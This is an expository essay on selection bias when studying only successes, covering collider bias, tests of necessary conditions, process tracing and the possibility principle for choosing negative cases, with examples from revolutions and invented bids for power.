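Collier and Mahoney differ more from King, Keohane and Verba on whether such studies are worth doing. Collier and Mahoney thought the studies could eliminate some explanations, suggest new ones and support reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. They argued that when little is known about an outcome, studying one or two cases closely may be better than studying many without understanding any well enough to measure the right things. But the two positions are closer than the strong wording suggests. Collier and Mahoney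 agreed that a researcher who leaves out contrasting cases gives up a lot, and they recommended including at least a secondary comparison. King, Keohane and Verba allowed, a few pages after their blunt advice, that a study of this kind could be a useful first step.

Critics who look for missing variation can also overlook truncation. King, Keohane and Verba criticised Michael Porter's *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990) because the ten countries he studied were nearly all competitive. Collier and Mahoney replied that Porter wanted to explain the success of particular industries, and he had included industries that failed. But he looked for those failures only in countries that were competitive overall or quickly becoming so. Because of this truncation, his study would tend to underestimate the effect of anything that makes a whole economy competitive.

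A historian could make the same mistake by comparing failed and successful uprisings within France, Russia and China. The study would include failures, but only from countries where a revolution eventually succeeded, so the historian could easily miss the national conditions that made success possible.

### False trade-offs among the winners

Studying only successes can also make two unrelated causes look connected. In a hypothetical set of 400 bids for power, half have a skilled leader and half take place during a crisis. Skilled leaders are equally common with and without a crisis. Either advantage is enough for success, and a bid with neither fails.

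| | Skilled leader | No skilled leader | Skilled share of all bids | Skilled share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 100 succeed | 100 succeed | 50% | 50% |
| No crisis | 100 succeed | 100 fail | 50% | 100% |

Among the 300 successes, every leader who won without a crisis was skilled, compared with half of those who won during a crisis. The correlation between skill and crisis is −0.5 among the successes and zero among all the bids. The negative correlation appears only because the successes exclude the 100 bids with neither advantage. A historian who studied only the successes might wrongly conclude that crises bring mediocre leaders forward, or that quiet times produce talented ones.

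Studying only successes can even reverse a real relationship. Suppose a bid succeeds if there is a crisis or a skilled leader, and that 60% of bids during a crisis have a skilled leader, compared with 40% of other bids. Among the successes, 60% of those during a crisis have a skilled leader, compared with 100% of the others. A study of successes alone would therefore find that skilled leaders are less common during crises, even though they are more common across all bids.

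This is collider bias, since skill and crisis both affect success and the historian looks only at successes. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) describes the classic medical version, which Berkson identified in the 1940s. Patients were in hospital with a symptom that only two diseases could cause. The diseases might be unrelated in the general population, but a patient in this group who did not have one must have had the other.

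The pattern can arise without causes. Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, gives an example that uses the binary digits of π and e. Price assumes that the digits of one number do not help predict the digits of the other. If we then discard every position where both digits are 1, a 1 in either number guarantees a 0 in the other at the remaining positions.

Researchers are now debating a possible case of this among elite performers. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players. At the highest adult levels, those with better peak performance tended to have performed worse in youth. But among young people and less accomplished performers, those who did well early generally did better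 later.

Michel Nivard replied that selection could produce the negative relationship. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes him as calling it "the mechanical consequence of selection". People who reach the top without early success must have had other advantages, just as the leaders who won without a crisis must have had skill. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, found such patterns in simulations and in chess and athletics data. The patterns depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that early success doesn't help people reach the very top, though these findings don't prove that it does.

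The review's figures on young athletes are harder to dismiss because they include people who failed. Güllich and colleagues report that 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors did not do so as adults. But the 18% who did is probably a much higher rate than among young athletes in general, so early success could still be a strong advantage.

A false correlation among winners can be negative, which looks like a trade-off, or positive, depending on how the causes combine. The invented success rates below illustrate this. Skill and crisis are again unrelated among all bids, and each is present in half of them.

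| How the causes combine | Neither | Skill only | Crisis only | Both | Skilled share of successes without a crisis | Skilled share of successes with a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Each triples the chance | 1% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 75% | 75% |
| Each helps far more alongside the other | 1% | 2% | 2% | 20% | 67% | 91% |

If skill and crisis each multiply the chance of success by a fixed factor, there is no false correlation between them among the successes. If having both raises the chance by more than that, they seem to go together. This last pattern may be the most relevant to revolutions. In Skocpol's account, for example, a social revolution needs both a state that has broken down and peasants who are able to revolt. A historian who studied only successful revolutions might then think that one condition tends to produce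 the other.

### Why closer study of the successes does not help

Historians who try to avoid these errors by studying each success in more detail are doing what political scientists call within-case analysis, or process tracing when it follows the steps that led to an outcome. This method is good at finding causes that nobody had thought of, but Collier and Mahoney argue that this strength creates a risk of its own, which they call "complexification based on extreme cases".

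Unusual factors tend to be strong in cases with extreme outcomes. A researcher who studies these cases closely will find those factors and may describe their role correctly, but would be wrong to assume that they matter as much in ordinary cases. Statisticians who study only extreme cases tend to underestimate the effect of the main cause, while case-study researchers may overestimate the importance of the new causes they discover.

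Porter concluded that the issues facing each nation were "unique", and Collier and Mahoney thought his choice of countries may have led him towards this conclusion. They found a similar problem in a 1974 book by Alexander George and Richard Smoke on American deterrence, the use of threats to stop an opponent from acting. Nearly all of its cases were failures of deterrence. This was reasonable for explaining why the failures took different forms, such as a sudden seizure or a limited probe, as George and Smoke wanted to do. But they also wrote that their cases showed that the standard theory of deterrence was oversimplified. Even if the simple theory were right in general, complicating factors would probably be strongest in the cases where deterrence failed.

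More detail about each case does not remove this bias, because it does not change which cases are in the study. A careful study would correctly find that a government with a civicness of 60 and a performance above 120 got a lot of help from other factors, but it still couldn't show how governments with a civicness of 60 usually perform.

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier is more hopeful and lists selection bias among the problems that such methods can help to address. They can prevent some errors. For example, if records show that a garrison changed sides before a leader spoke to it, the speech did not cause the change. But those records do not show how many equally good speakers failed to win over a garrison elsewhere.

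Collier and Mahoney also allowed that causes may work differently in extreme cases. An unusual mix of causes in a great revolution might result from selection, or it might reflect a real difference between great revolutions and smaller ones. They thought qualitative research still needed procedures for telling the two apart.

### Which claims about leaders and movements are at risk?

The no-variance error can undermine claims that winners succeeded because of a trait they all shared, such as a persuasive leader or a disciplined party. These claims probably overstate the trait's effect, especially if it was also common among the losers.

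Limiting the evidence to movements that did well (truncation) can hide a trait's effect, which weakens claims that the trait made little difference. Even if large parties won similar shares of the vote whether their speakers were good or bad, good speaking might still help explain why they did better than parties that won 2%.

Claims about how advantages go together may rest on false correlations. For example, selection could make it appear that crises bring mediocre leaders to power or that great crises produce great leaders, depending on how skill and crisis combine. Complexification is the main danger when a claim that movements in general succeed through rare combinations of circumstances is based on a few famous victories.

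## When is a study of successes alone sound?

A study of successes alone can be sound when its claim does not depend on how much a condition raises the chance of success, which such a study cannot show. If a historian claims that revolutions never happen without a crisis of the state, a single revolution in a stable state would refute the claim. Successes can also show that something is possible, and close study of one success can help explain how it came about.

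### Testing a necessary condition

The claim about state crises treats a crisis as a necessary condition for revolution. A sufficient condition is one after which the outcome always occurs. Political scientists often explain events in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, sampled 107 articles from three journals of comparative politics and found that more than half treated causation this way.

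Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of his 1998 article, argued that tests of necessity and sufficiency require opposite research designs. To test whether a state crisis is sufficient for a social revolution, researchers should collect crises and check whether a revolution followed each one. To test whether a crisis is necessary, they should collect revolutions and check whether a crisis preceded each. Dion thinks selecting on the dependent variable in this way is the right method for testing necessity. A crisis without a revolution shows that crises are not sufficient, but it cannot refute the claim that they are necessary.

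Dion used Bayes' rule to work out how many successes such a test requires. Let N be the hypothesis that X is necessary, so that every success has it. If X is not necessary, a share *a* of successes have it anyway. After n successes that all have X, the probability of N is:

P(N | n successes with X) = P(N) / [P(N) + (1 − P(N)) × aⁿ]

Dion set both P(N), the prior probability that X is necessary, and *a* at 0.5. One success with X then raises the probability of necessity to 67%, and five raise it to 97%. One success without X reduces it to zero. On these figures, a study of five revolutions is large enough.

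The answer depends heavily on *a*, though:

| Share of successes that would have X anyway (*a*) | Probability of necessity after 5 successes with X | Successes needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 28 |
| 0.99 | 51% | 293 |

If *a* is 0.9, there is a 59% chance that all five successes would have had X even if it were unnecessary, so finding it in all five is weak evidence. Initial doubts matter less. When *a* is 0.5, someone who gave necessity only a 10% chance at the start would need 8 successes instead of 5. Dion therefore thought the most difficult objection to Skocpol was that anyone who looked could find a state crisis anywhere, not that her theory seemed unlikely from the start.

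A single misread document could also seem to refute a strict claim of necessity. In 2000, the political scientists Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz proposed a two-step method that allows for such errors. Researchers first check whether the successes that seem to lack X are few enough to be mistakes in the data. For example, if historians misclassify 5% of cases, a set of 20 successes will contain at least one mistake 64% of the time, so one exception is weak evidence against the claim. Four exceptions would be hard to dismiss, since four or more mistakes would occur less than 2% of the time. In the second step, researchers check whether the condition is trivial.

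Some critics reject claims that allow no exceptions. Clark, Gilligan and Golder, in *A simple multivariate test for asymmetric hypotheses*, consider deterministic tests inappropriate in the social world. They argue that ordinary statistical models can test claims of necessity if the models let the effect of one cause depend on another. These models need data on failures as well as successes.

Dion argued that only research can show whether exceptionless conditions exist, and that taking exceptions seriously can lead to discoveries. For example, the economic historian Robert Fogel asked why antislavery arguments gained ground in the United States between 1843 and 1857, when the economy was generally prosperous. This is puzzling only if economic arguments need hard times to succeed. Fogel found a hidden depression among northern workers. But searching for a missing condition can also protect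 a bad theory. If "crisis" can mean almost anything, researchers will find one before every revolution. Dion warned against stretching concepts in this way.

The successes also have to be chosen for reasons unrelated to X. In Dion's example, a researcher who suspects that revolutions need charismatic leaders must not choose revolutions in any way connected with such leaders. Choosing famous revolutions can break this rule, because a celebrated leader can make a revolution famous. Dion saw a subtler version of this problem in Skocpol's work. Skocpol came to study France through general reading on political development in Western Europe, and that literature emphasises crises of the state.

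The cases must also have the outcome that the condition is said to be necessary for. In a 1981 book, Richard Lebow listed four necessary conditions for successful deterrence, such as communicating a commitment to the opponent. He examined 13 crises in which deterrence had failed and found that 8 met all four conditions. Dion points out that these 8 don't count against the conditions, because a necessary condition does not guarantee success. But he also claims that the other 5 support them, which seems too generous. Lebow had chosen only failures, so none of the 5 could have refuted the claim by turning out to be a success.

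### Trivial necessary conditions

Having a tax system passes a test for necessary conditions that uses only successes, because countries that have had social revolutions collected taxes. But so did nearly all the countries that have not had one. Taxation is therefore a trivial necessary condition, meaning one that is present almost everywhere whether or not the outcome occurs.

Two invented sets of 1,000 bids for power show why this matters. In each set, 10 bids succeed and all 10 have X.

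| | X is common | X is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Bids with X | 960 | 100 |
| Success rate with X | 1.04% | 10% |
| Success rate without X | 0% | 0% |
| Probability that X is necessary | 60% | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses Dion's formula with even starting odds. It sets *a* to the share of all bids that had X, because that is the share we would expect among the successes if X made no difference. A historian who studied only the 10 successes would find X in every one and could not tell which column applied. Choosing a sensible value for *a* therefore usually requires knowing something about the failures, even though the formula counts only successes.

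Even if we were certain that X is necessary for success, we would not know how likely a bid with X is to succeed. If every success has X, that chance is P(S | X) = P(S) / P(X). When 1% of all bids succeed, it can be anything from 1%, if every bid has X, to 100%, if only the successful bids have it.

Braumoeller and Goertz's second step checks for triviality by looking at how common the condition is in the negative cases. Triviality is also a problem in qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method that treats conditions and outcomes as sets. According to *Realists and Idealists in QCA*, conditions that pass QCA's test of necessity are often trivial, so leading scholars consider a separate relevance score important.

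Comparing successes with failures can mislead too. Dion illustrates this with American presidential elections. Graduation ceremonies precede every election but also take place in years without one, so a comparison would correctly reject them as a necessary condition. It would also reject oxygen, which is necessary, and accept election-night television programmes, which appear almost only when there is an election but are a result of it. Researchers need some idea of how a condition could matter as well as a count of how often it occurs.

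Triviality weakens Dion's defence of Skocpol, which reads her as claiming that foreign threats are necessary for revolution, not sufficient. A looser measure of threat would add many threatened cases without a revolution to Geddes's table. Dion dismissed such cases as irrelevant. He is right that they could not refute Skocpol's claim, but they would raise *a*. If the looser measure counted 90% of comparable periods as threatened, finding a threat before all three revolutions in the table would raise the probability that threats are necessary from 50% to only 58%.

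### Do failures also count as evidence of necessity?

Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, challenged the view that only successes help to test a necessary condition, arguing that every case in a carefully defined population does. When he reanalysed two well-known studies, sampling from all the cases gave more confidence that a condition was necessary than sampling only from the successes.

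The disagreement is about what else would differ if X were necessary. In the invented example below, if X is unnecessary, two of the 100 bids succeed without it. If X is necessary, those two successes cannot occur, and other cases must replace them.

| | X is unnecessary | X is necessary, success rate unchanged | X is necessary, X equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with X | 8 | 10 | 8 |
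| Success without X | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure with X | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Failure without X | 18 | 18 | 20 |

A case supports the claim that X is necessary for success if cases of that kind are more common when the claim is true. If the success rate stays at 10% whether or not X is necessary, only successes with X become more common. If the share of cases with X stays the same instead, only failures without X become more common. Seawright objected that earlier writers had held one of these totals constant, which he thought was not generally appropriate. If both can change, successes with X, failures with X and failures without X may all become slightly more common, and each then supports necessity a little.

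In this example, the failures add almost nothing. Suppose a survey of 100 bids finds 9 successes with X, 72 failures with X and 19 failures without X. From even starting odds, the probability that X is necessary rises to about 88%, whichever total stays constant, and also if the two missing cases are spread in proportion over the other three kinds. A researcher who looked only at the 9 successes would get 88% as well. The failures would add much confidence only if necessity changed the expected number of successes, or the share of failures with X, by more than it does here.

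Clarke (2002), in *The Reverend and the Ravens*, argued in reply that Seawright's method relied on an assumption no Bayesian would make, and connected the dispute to an older philosophical puzzle, the paradox of the ravens. Braumoeller and Goertz (2002), in *Watching Your Posterior*, saw the method as a fundamental critique of their own procedure and Dion's, and responded to it. Seawright (2002), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, replied to both and described the question as complex and deserving of further discussion.

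When the outcome is rare, successes are a sensible place to start testing whether a condition is necessary, because there are few of them to check and any one could refute the claim. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* similarly says that researchers testing necessary conditions should often select on the dependent variable if they have enough information to do so.

### What one success proves

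An existence proof is a single positive case that shows that something can happen. In December 1956, Fidel Castro landed in Cuba with 81 other men, and just over two years later the government fell. This refutes any theory that a movement starting with so few men can never take power, no matter how many such movements failed elsewhere.

How much a case proves depends on how accurately it is described. Castro's 82 men were not the only opposition to the Cuban dictator, Fulgencio Batista. The more the other groups contributed to his fall, the less the case shows about what such a small group can do.

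A single success shows that a group can take power, but not how often such attempts succeed. If 1,000 groups each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking power, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. We should therefore expect history to contain some successes even if nearly every attempt was very unlikely to succeed.

A single success shows that the circumstances as a whole, including any that nobody recorded, allowed the outcome, but it doesn't identify which of them caused it. A movement with a brilliant speaker may have won because the treasury was empty and the army had stopped obeying orders, and it might have won with a dull speaker too.

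People may not be able to repeat a success at will. The Wright brothers could fly four times on 17 December 1903 because they controlled most of what the flights required. A revolutionary can copy Lenin's pamphlets and the organisation of his party, but cannot make the government's army lose a world war. Governments also learn from revolutions elsewhere, so the same plan may work less well the second time. These limits also apply when writers cite Lenin or Hitler to show that an AI could gain power through persuasion.

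### Explaining a single success

Historians often want to explain one event and have little interest in a general rule. Mahoney and Goertz (2006), in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, call this a "causes-of-effects" approach because it starts from an outcome and works back to its causes. Statistical research usually estimates the average effect of a cause across many cases. Mahoney and Goertz defend questions about single events, such as why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, as scientific. Mahoney and Terrie add that the standard problem of selection bias does not arise when a study includes every case its explanation is meant to cover.

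The Challenger disaster also shows the danger of looking only at cases with the outcome, even when explaining a single event. The presidential commission that investigated the explosion in 1986 found that, before the launch, managers had considered temperature only for earlier flights with damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Among those flights, temperature seemed to make no difference. When the commission included flights without seal damage, it found that all four of the coldest flights had damaged seals, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones.

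Comparing a few cases has also lost favour among specialists. Seawright writes in *Beyond Mill* that qualitative methodologists no longer pay sustained attention to Geddes's criticism, which others have disputed. A newer objection is that such comparisons cannot establish causes because they rest on implausible assumptions. This objection makes process tracing more important.

Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman claim more for studies of successes alone than Geddes does, who left the testing of explanations to other research. In the approach they set out in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), evidence from a single case can test an explanation if that evidence is more likely under one explanation than under a rival. Fairfield and Charman (2018) also defend moving back and forth between theory and evidence, so the case that suggested an explanation can help to test it.

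For example, suppose a garrison joined a successful uprising just after a famous speech. One historian thinks the speech persuaded the soldiers, and another thinks they joined because the government had not paid them. A soldier's letter praises the speech. If the chance of finding such a letter is 40% on the first explanation and 10% on the second, the letter favours the first by 4 to 1. Records also show a protest over pay a week earlier, which was three times as likely if pay was the soldiers' reason. If the two explanations started with even odds, the letter and the protest together give odds of 4 to 3 for the speech, or a 57% chance that it was decisive. Historians can therefore make progress on the cause of a success without directly studying a failure.

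The method is stricter than much process tracing. In the exchange that followed their 2022 book, *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*, Fairfield and Charman wrote that reconstructing a causal process does not test it, because each step may fit a rival explanation equally well. They were studying the origins of Covid-19, and thought a writer could tell a story that seemed coherent about either natural transmission from animals or a laboratory leak.

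The probabilities in the garrison example, however, include how often unpaid soldiers protest and how often soldiers praise speeches that did not change their minds. To judge these, a historian needs to know about other garrisons, including some that stayed loyal. Fairfield and Charman accept that such judgements are partly subjective. The failures may therefore still affect the conclusion through the historian's background knowledge, even if they never appear in the study.

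Fairfield and Charman also have a more relaxed view of case selection than Geddes. In *Case Selection* (2022), they base the choice on how much information a case should provide. In a talk summarised in the University of Washington's *Tasha Fairfield* (2019), Fairfield said that researchers can expect to learn from any case and do not need to list the whole population first. Bennett, in *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), agrees with most of this advice but thinks it very useful to list several important cases and do some preliminary research on them.

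It is harder to apply the lessons of one case to others, a problem Alan Jacobs raised in the same symposium as Bennett. Fairfield and Charman had used evidence from the Philippines and Vietnam to compare explanations of democratic mobilisation in Southeast Asia. The evidence favoured an explanation based on independent communal elites, and they applied this conclusion to the whole region because they had defined the competing explanations to cover it. Jacobs pointed out that if they had defined the explanations to cover all autocracies, the same evidence would have supported a conclusion about all autocracies.

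Fairfield and Charman replied that researchers can also consider a "patchwork" explanation, in which communal elites mattered in the Philippines and Vietnam but economic decline mattered elsewhere in the region. Researchers cannot distinguish this from the general explanation using evidence from those two countries alone, so they would have to look at another, such as Burma. Fairfield and Charman prefer to start with the simpler explanation and add complications if it fails. This is a reasonable way to begin, but until someone examines other countries, the general conclusion depends on that preference for simplicity.

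The same reasoning applies to the invented bids for power in versions A and B. The successes are identical in both, so by Fairfield and Charman's rule they give no reason to prefer either version. In version A, 90% of the failures had an orator, compared with 10% in version B, so one failed bid chosen at random would change the odds between the versions by a factor of 9. A researcher who wanted the most informative case would therefore choose a failure.

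## Which failures should be compared with the successes?

A researcher who accepts that failures matter still has to decide which ones to study, because there are millions of times and places in which no social revolution occurred. The United States in 1900, Canada in 1890 and Australia in 1950 are all negative cases in the plain sense, but Skocpol considered none of them, and hardly anyone thinks she should have. Mahoney and Goertz (2004) start from this puzzle in *The Possibility Principle*.

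### The ravens paradox

An older puzzle from the philosophy of science underlies this one. In 1945 Carl Hempel considered the claim that all ravens are black, which is logically equivalent to the claim that everything that is not black is not a raven. A yellow pencil fits the second claim. If a general claim gains support from the things that fit it, the pencil also supports the claim about ravens, yet nobody expects to learn about ravens by examining pencils.

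A common reply is that the pencil supports the claim, but only negligibly. Suppose there are 100 ravens and about a billion things that are not black, and the rival hypothesis is that 10 of the ravens are white. If the rival is true, a random raven has a 10% chance of being white, so checking one is a real test. A random thing that is not black has only about a 1 in 100 million chance of being a white raven, so someone who checks one and finds a pencil learns almost nothing.

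The United States in 1900 is a poor test of Skocpol's theory. On one reading, the theory says that a social revolution follows whenever the state breaks down and peasants are able to revolt. The United States had no breakdown and no revolution, so it fits, as do Canada and Australia. A researcher could collect thousands of cases that fit without looking at a single country where the state did break down.

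Seawright and Clarke disagree about which cases can test a necessary condition, and also about which can test a sufficient one. Seawright thinks that even a case with neither the cause nor the outcome is relevant. In *Exercises for Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)*, Goertz (2022) summarises Clarke's objection that such cases confirm a claim only in the way that yellow pencils and blue books would.

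### How irrelevant cases change a comparison

Irrelevant cases can make a relationship appear where none exists, as the sociologist Charles Ragin explains in *Analytic Induction for Social Research* (2023). Countries that were never candidates for an outcome tend to lack its proposed causes as well. A case with neither the cause nor the outcome strengthens a correlation, just as a case with both does, so including many such countries makes the correlation too strong. It also enlarges the sample, which makes the result look more certain.

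In the invented example below, revolution was a real possibility in 40 countries, and defeat in war did not make it more or less likely. The other two rows each add 1,000 countries where revolution was impossible.

| Countries in the study | Revolutions after a defeat | Revolutions without a defeat |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 real candidates | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Plus 1,000 hopeless cases without a defeat | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 1,020 (0.5%) |
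| Plus 1,000 hopeless cases with a defeat | 5 of 1,020 (0.5%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

In the second row, defeat seems to make revolution 51 times as likely, while in the third it seems to prevent revolution almost entirely. The direction of the error depends on whether the hopeless cases had the proposed cause.

This helps explain two conflicting accounts of what worried Mahoney and Goertz. Ragin cites them for the danger that irrelevant cases inflate a relationship, while *Appendix F*, which explains the choice of negative cases in a study of economic nationalism and government intervention, cites them for the danger that irrelevant cases hide one. *Appendix F* adds that this danger is tolerable because a relationship that still shows up must be stronger than it looks. That defence works for cases like those in the third row but fails for cases like those in the second, which are probably more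 common.

The choice of comparison cases may have changed a finding in research on "diversionary war", the idea that leaders use force abroad to distract voters from trouble at home. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job treated every quarter of a year as a chance for the American president to use force, and found that domestic politics had a large influence. James Meernik later studied only occasions that offered an opportunity to use force. Goertz points out that the influence of domestic politics, the main finding of the earlier study, then disappeared.

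### The possibility principle

Mahoney and Goertz advise researchers to "select only negative cases where the outcome of interest is possible". They regard the rest as uninformative. Since almost anything is possible in some sense, they supply two rules for deciding:

- **Rule of inclusion:** a negative case is relevant if at least one of the theory's explanatory conditions has a value that favours the outcome.
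- **Rule of exclusion:** a negative case is irrelevant if any condition has a value that predicts the outcome will not occur.

If the rules of inclusion and exclusion conflict, exclusion takes precedence. Barbara Harff's 2003 study of genocide, which follows the same logic informally, shows why. Harff noted that 36 of 37 genocides had happened during or just after a political upheaval, such as a civil war or the collapse of a regime, and left out countries that had had no upheaval. Suppose we are testing the theory that ethnic divisions cause genocide. Canada has such divisions, so the rule of inclusion would admit it, but the rule of exclusion removes it because it has been politically stable.

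Each of the two rules addresses one of the errors in the table. The rule of inclusion removes cases that have none of the proposed causes, because keeping them would make the theory look better than it is. The rule of exclusion can remove cases like Canada, which have a proposed cause but no real chance of the outcome, and would make the theory look worse than it is.

Both rules apply only to negative cases. If a revolution breaks out in a country where the theory implied that it was impossible, the researcher has to keep the case. In this respect the possibility principle differs from a scope condition, which limits the places and times to which a theory applies and so can exclude revolutions that happened. Skocpol set aside the Cuban Revolution of 1959, and Goertz points out that this must have been a scope condition, because the revolution happened. The same is true of Mexico in 1910 and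 Bolivia in 1952, which complicated the argument over Geddes's table.

Researchers do not always know whether they are using a scope condition or the rule of exclusion. Those who study the welfare state usually cover only rich countries, and they tend to call this a scope condition. But the poor countries they leave out are all negative cases, so Goertz thinks these researchers are really applying the rule of exclusion, on the grounds that poverty rules out a developed welfare state. A scope condition implies that the theory may be wrong about poor countries, whereas the rule of exclusion implies that wealth is part of the explanation, even if it does not explain the differences among rich countries.

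### Skocpol's theory under the two rules

Skocpol's theory has two main conditions, so a country without a social revolution falls into one of four groups:

| State broke down | Peasants able to revolt | Example without a social revolution | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | United States in 1900 | No |
| Yes | No | England during the Civil War | Yes |
| No | Yes | Russia in 1905 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | None among Skocpol's cases | Yes |

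The rule of inclusion removes only the first group, but that group contains most of the world for most of its history. Skocpol's own contrast cases remain, though Prussia after 1806 and Japan in the late nineteenth century are less obvious because neither state broke down. They qualify easily if the researcher counts foreign pressure, one of the causes of breakdown, as a separate condition. The set of relevant failures therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the theory into conditions.

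The most important failures to compare are countries that had all the supposed causes but no revolution. Goertz observes that scholars usually know the successes in their field well, so they rarely propose a theory that a famous success contradicts. They know much less about the failures. If a theory of this kind is wrong, the contradicting evidence is most likely to come from one of these countries. The best single new case for testing Skocpol's theory would be a country with independent villages where the state broke down but no social revolution followed.

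The nine Latin American countries in Geddes's test would also pass the rule of inclusion if their villages were as independent as she thought. So would their years without a defeat, which Sekhon needed to compare rates. Only Skocpol's scope conditions exclude these cases.

Other researchers on revolution have chosen failures in a similar way. In a 1997 study of revolutions in the Third World, John Foran counted a period as a negative case only if at least one of his five main conditions was present. Jeff Goodwin did much the same in *No Other Way Out* (2001). Goertz suggests that Tilly's "revolutionary situations", only some of which end in revolution, could serve the same purpose. Their advantage is that they are defined independently of the theory being tested.

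### Does the principle favour the theory under test?

Under the rule of inclusion, researchers use a theory to choose the evidence they test it against. Someone who thinks defeat in war causes revolution will collect countries that lost wars, while someone who thinks charismatic leaders cause it will collect countries that had one. Both may find support for their theories, but their results would be hard to compare because they used different failures. A fairer comparison would test both theories against every failure that is relevant under either one.

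In 2009 the statistician David Freedman objected that if a theory has a single condition, the rule of inclusion removes every case with neither the condition nor the outcome. The researcher then cannot work out how often the outcome occurs without the condition. Goertz replies that the rule is meant for theories with several conditions, where it removes only cases with none of them. Russia in 1905, for example, had no breakdown of the state but stays in the study because its peasants could revolt.

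This reply is correct, but it does not entirely solve the problem. Suppose there are 400 countries, 100 in each of the four groups above, and 10 in each group have a revolution, so that neither condition matters. Among the countries with neither condition, the rule removes the 90 that had no revolution but keeps the 10 that did. The revolution rate is then 20 in 200, or 10%, where the state broke down, and 20 in 110, or 18%, where it did not, so breakdown seems to protect against revolution. The distortion disappears if the researcher compares only countries whose peasants could revolt, where the rate is 10% with or without a breakdown. Researchers who use the rule should therefore hold another condition constant when comparing countries.

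Scholars of war usually avoid this distortion differently. Many study only "politically relevant" pairs of countries, meaning neighbours and pairs that include a major power, and drop all other pairs, including any that fought wars. In the invented example, this approach would remove the 10 revolutions in countries with neither condition and correct the comparison. But the researcher would then never see those 10 revolutions, which are the best evidence that something is wrong with the theory.

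Ragin gives a counterexample in which the principle fails completely. Suppose a theory holds that any one of four conditions is enough to produce the outcome. If the theory is true, the only failures are cases with none of the four. The rule of inclusion removes all of these cases, which leaves the researcher with a no-variance design. Goertz accepts this but says that such theories are extremely rare in comparative research.

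### Where does impossibility begin?

Many conditions vary by degree, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Mahoney and Goertz let analysts choose their own but say they must justify it, and note that in practice the cut-off is often above the midpoint of the scale. In his exercises, Goertz suspects most qualitative researchers set it much higher.

*Appendix F* objects that any such choice is subjective and open to counterargument. The author tried to follow the advice, using first the median of each condition as the cut-off and then the average, but hardly any cases dropped out, apparently because the study already covered only certain sectors and sizes. The author instead used the conditions to find the cases in which intervention had been most likely, and picked four of them at random. This seems a sensible adaptation, because it replaces the question of which failures could never have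 succeeded, which may have no good answer, with the easier question of which came closest to success.

The difficulty of drawing a boundary predates the principle, and Ragin illustrates it with mass protests against the austerity that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) demanded from indebted countries. The protests are easy to list, but the comparison group could be all poor countries without protests. It could also be narrowed to those with heavy debts, then to those that had recently negotiated over their debts, then to those on which the IMF imposed conditions, and finally to those on which it imposed severe ones. Each step removes countries that could hardly have had such a protest, but it also leaves fewer cases for statistical analysis, which is why Ragin thinks quantitative researchers tend to stop too early.

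A more basic objection is that "possible" fits theories of necessary and sufficient conditions better than theories about probabilities. On a probabilistic theory, a revolution in the United States in 1900 had some very small chance of happening. The researcher then has to decide how small a chance to ignore, even though unlikely events sometimes happen. In a 2004 study of nuclear proliferation, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that every country that had acquired nuclear weapons, except Pakistan, was above a certain level of industrial capacity. Before Pakistan succeeded, a researcher who treated that level as a requirement would have classed its programme as irrelevant. Harff's rule also has one exception among 37 genocides.

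Researchers can test whether an exclusion matters by running the analysis with and without it. In a 2019 study of mass killing, Hong and Kim followed Harff in studying only countries in upheaval, then repeated the analysis with all the countries for which they had data. The results were similar. When the results differ, readers at least know that the conclusion depends on the exclusion.

### Can an "irrelevant" failure be worth studying?

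A case may be useless for comparing rates and still be worth studying closely. Mikkelsen (2017) makes this argument in *Negative Case Selection* about research that combines QCA with process tracing. Specialists in these methods call a case "individually irrelevant" if it has neither the outcome nor any combination of conditions that the analysis found sufficient for the outcome. They usually recommend studying such a case only alongside a nearly identical success, but often no suitable match exists.

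Mikkelsen's example is Sabina Avdagic's study of why some Western European governments in the 1990s relied on "social pacts", which are economic agreements negotiated with unions and employers. Italy's pact resulted from the combination of an electorally weak government, the need to meet the European Union's criteria for monetary union, and moderately centralised unions. Sweden also missed the criteria, but its unions were not moderately centralised, and it did not rely on a pact. Mikkelsen recommends studying Sweden even though it does not closely match Italy. If the process that supposedly produced Italy's pact also occurred in Sweden, the explanation of Italy's success needs revising.

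To explain why a garrison joined an uprising after a famous speech, it would be useful to look for soldiers elsewhere who were equally moved by a speech but stayed in their barracks. If there were any, persuasion alone cannot have been enough. The two uprisings don't have to be alike in every other respect.

Ragin rejects the idea of a negative case. Failures usually have little in common except that the outcome did not occur, so he prefers to ask what happened instead. For example, a country without an IMF protest may have had martial law. Bids for power also fail in different ways. The police arrest some groups before they act, the government placates others with reforms, and some lose a civil war. A condition that helps a movement escape the police may do nothing for it in a war, and a single success rate would hide this difference. But estimating the chance of success still requires counting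 all these failures together.

### Excluding failures in hindsight

Every failure excluded from the comparison raises the base rate of success. Suppose a historian looks at the 1,000 invented bids for power, 10 of which succeeded, and excludes 600 of the 990 failures after deciding they never had a chance. The base rate rises from 10 in 1,000, or 1%, to 10 in 400, or 2.5%.

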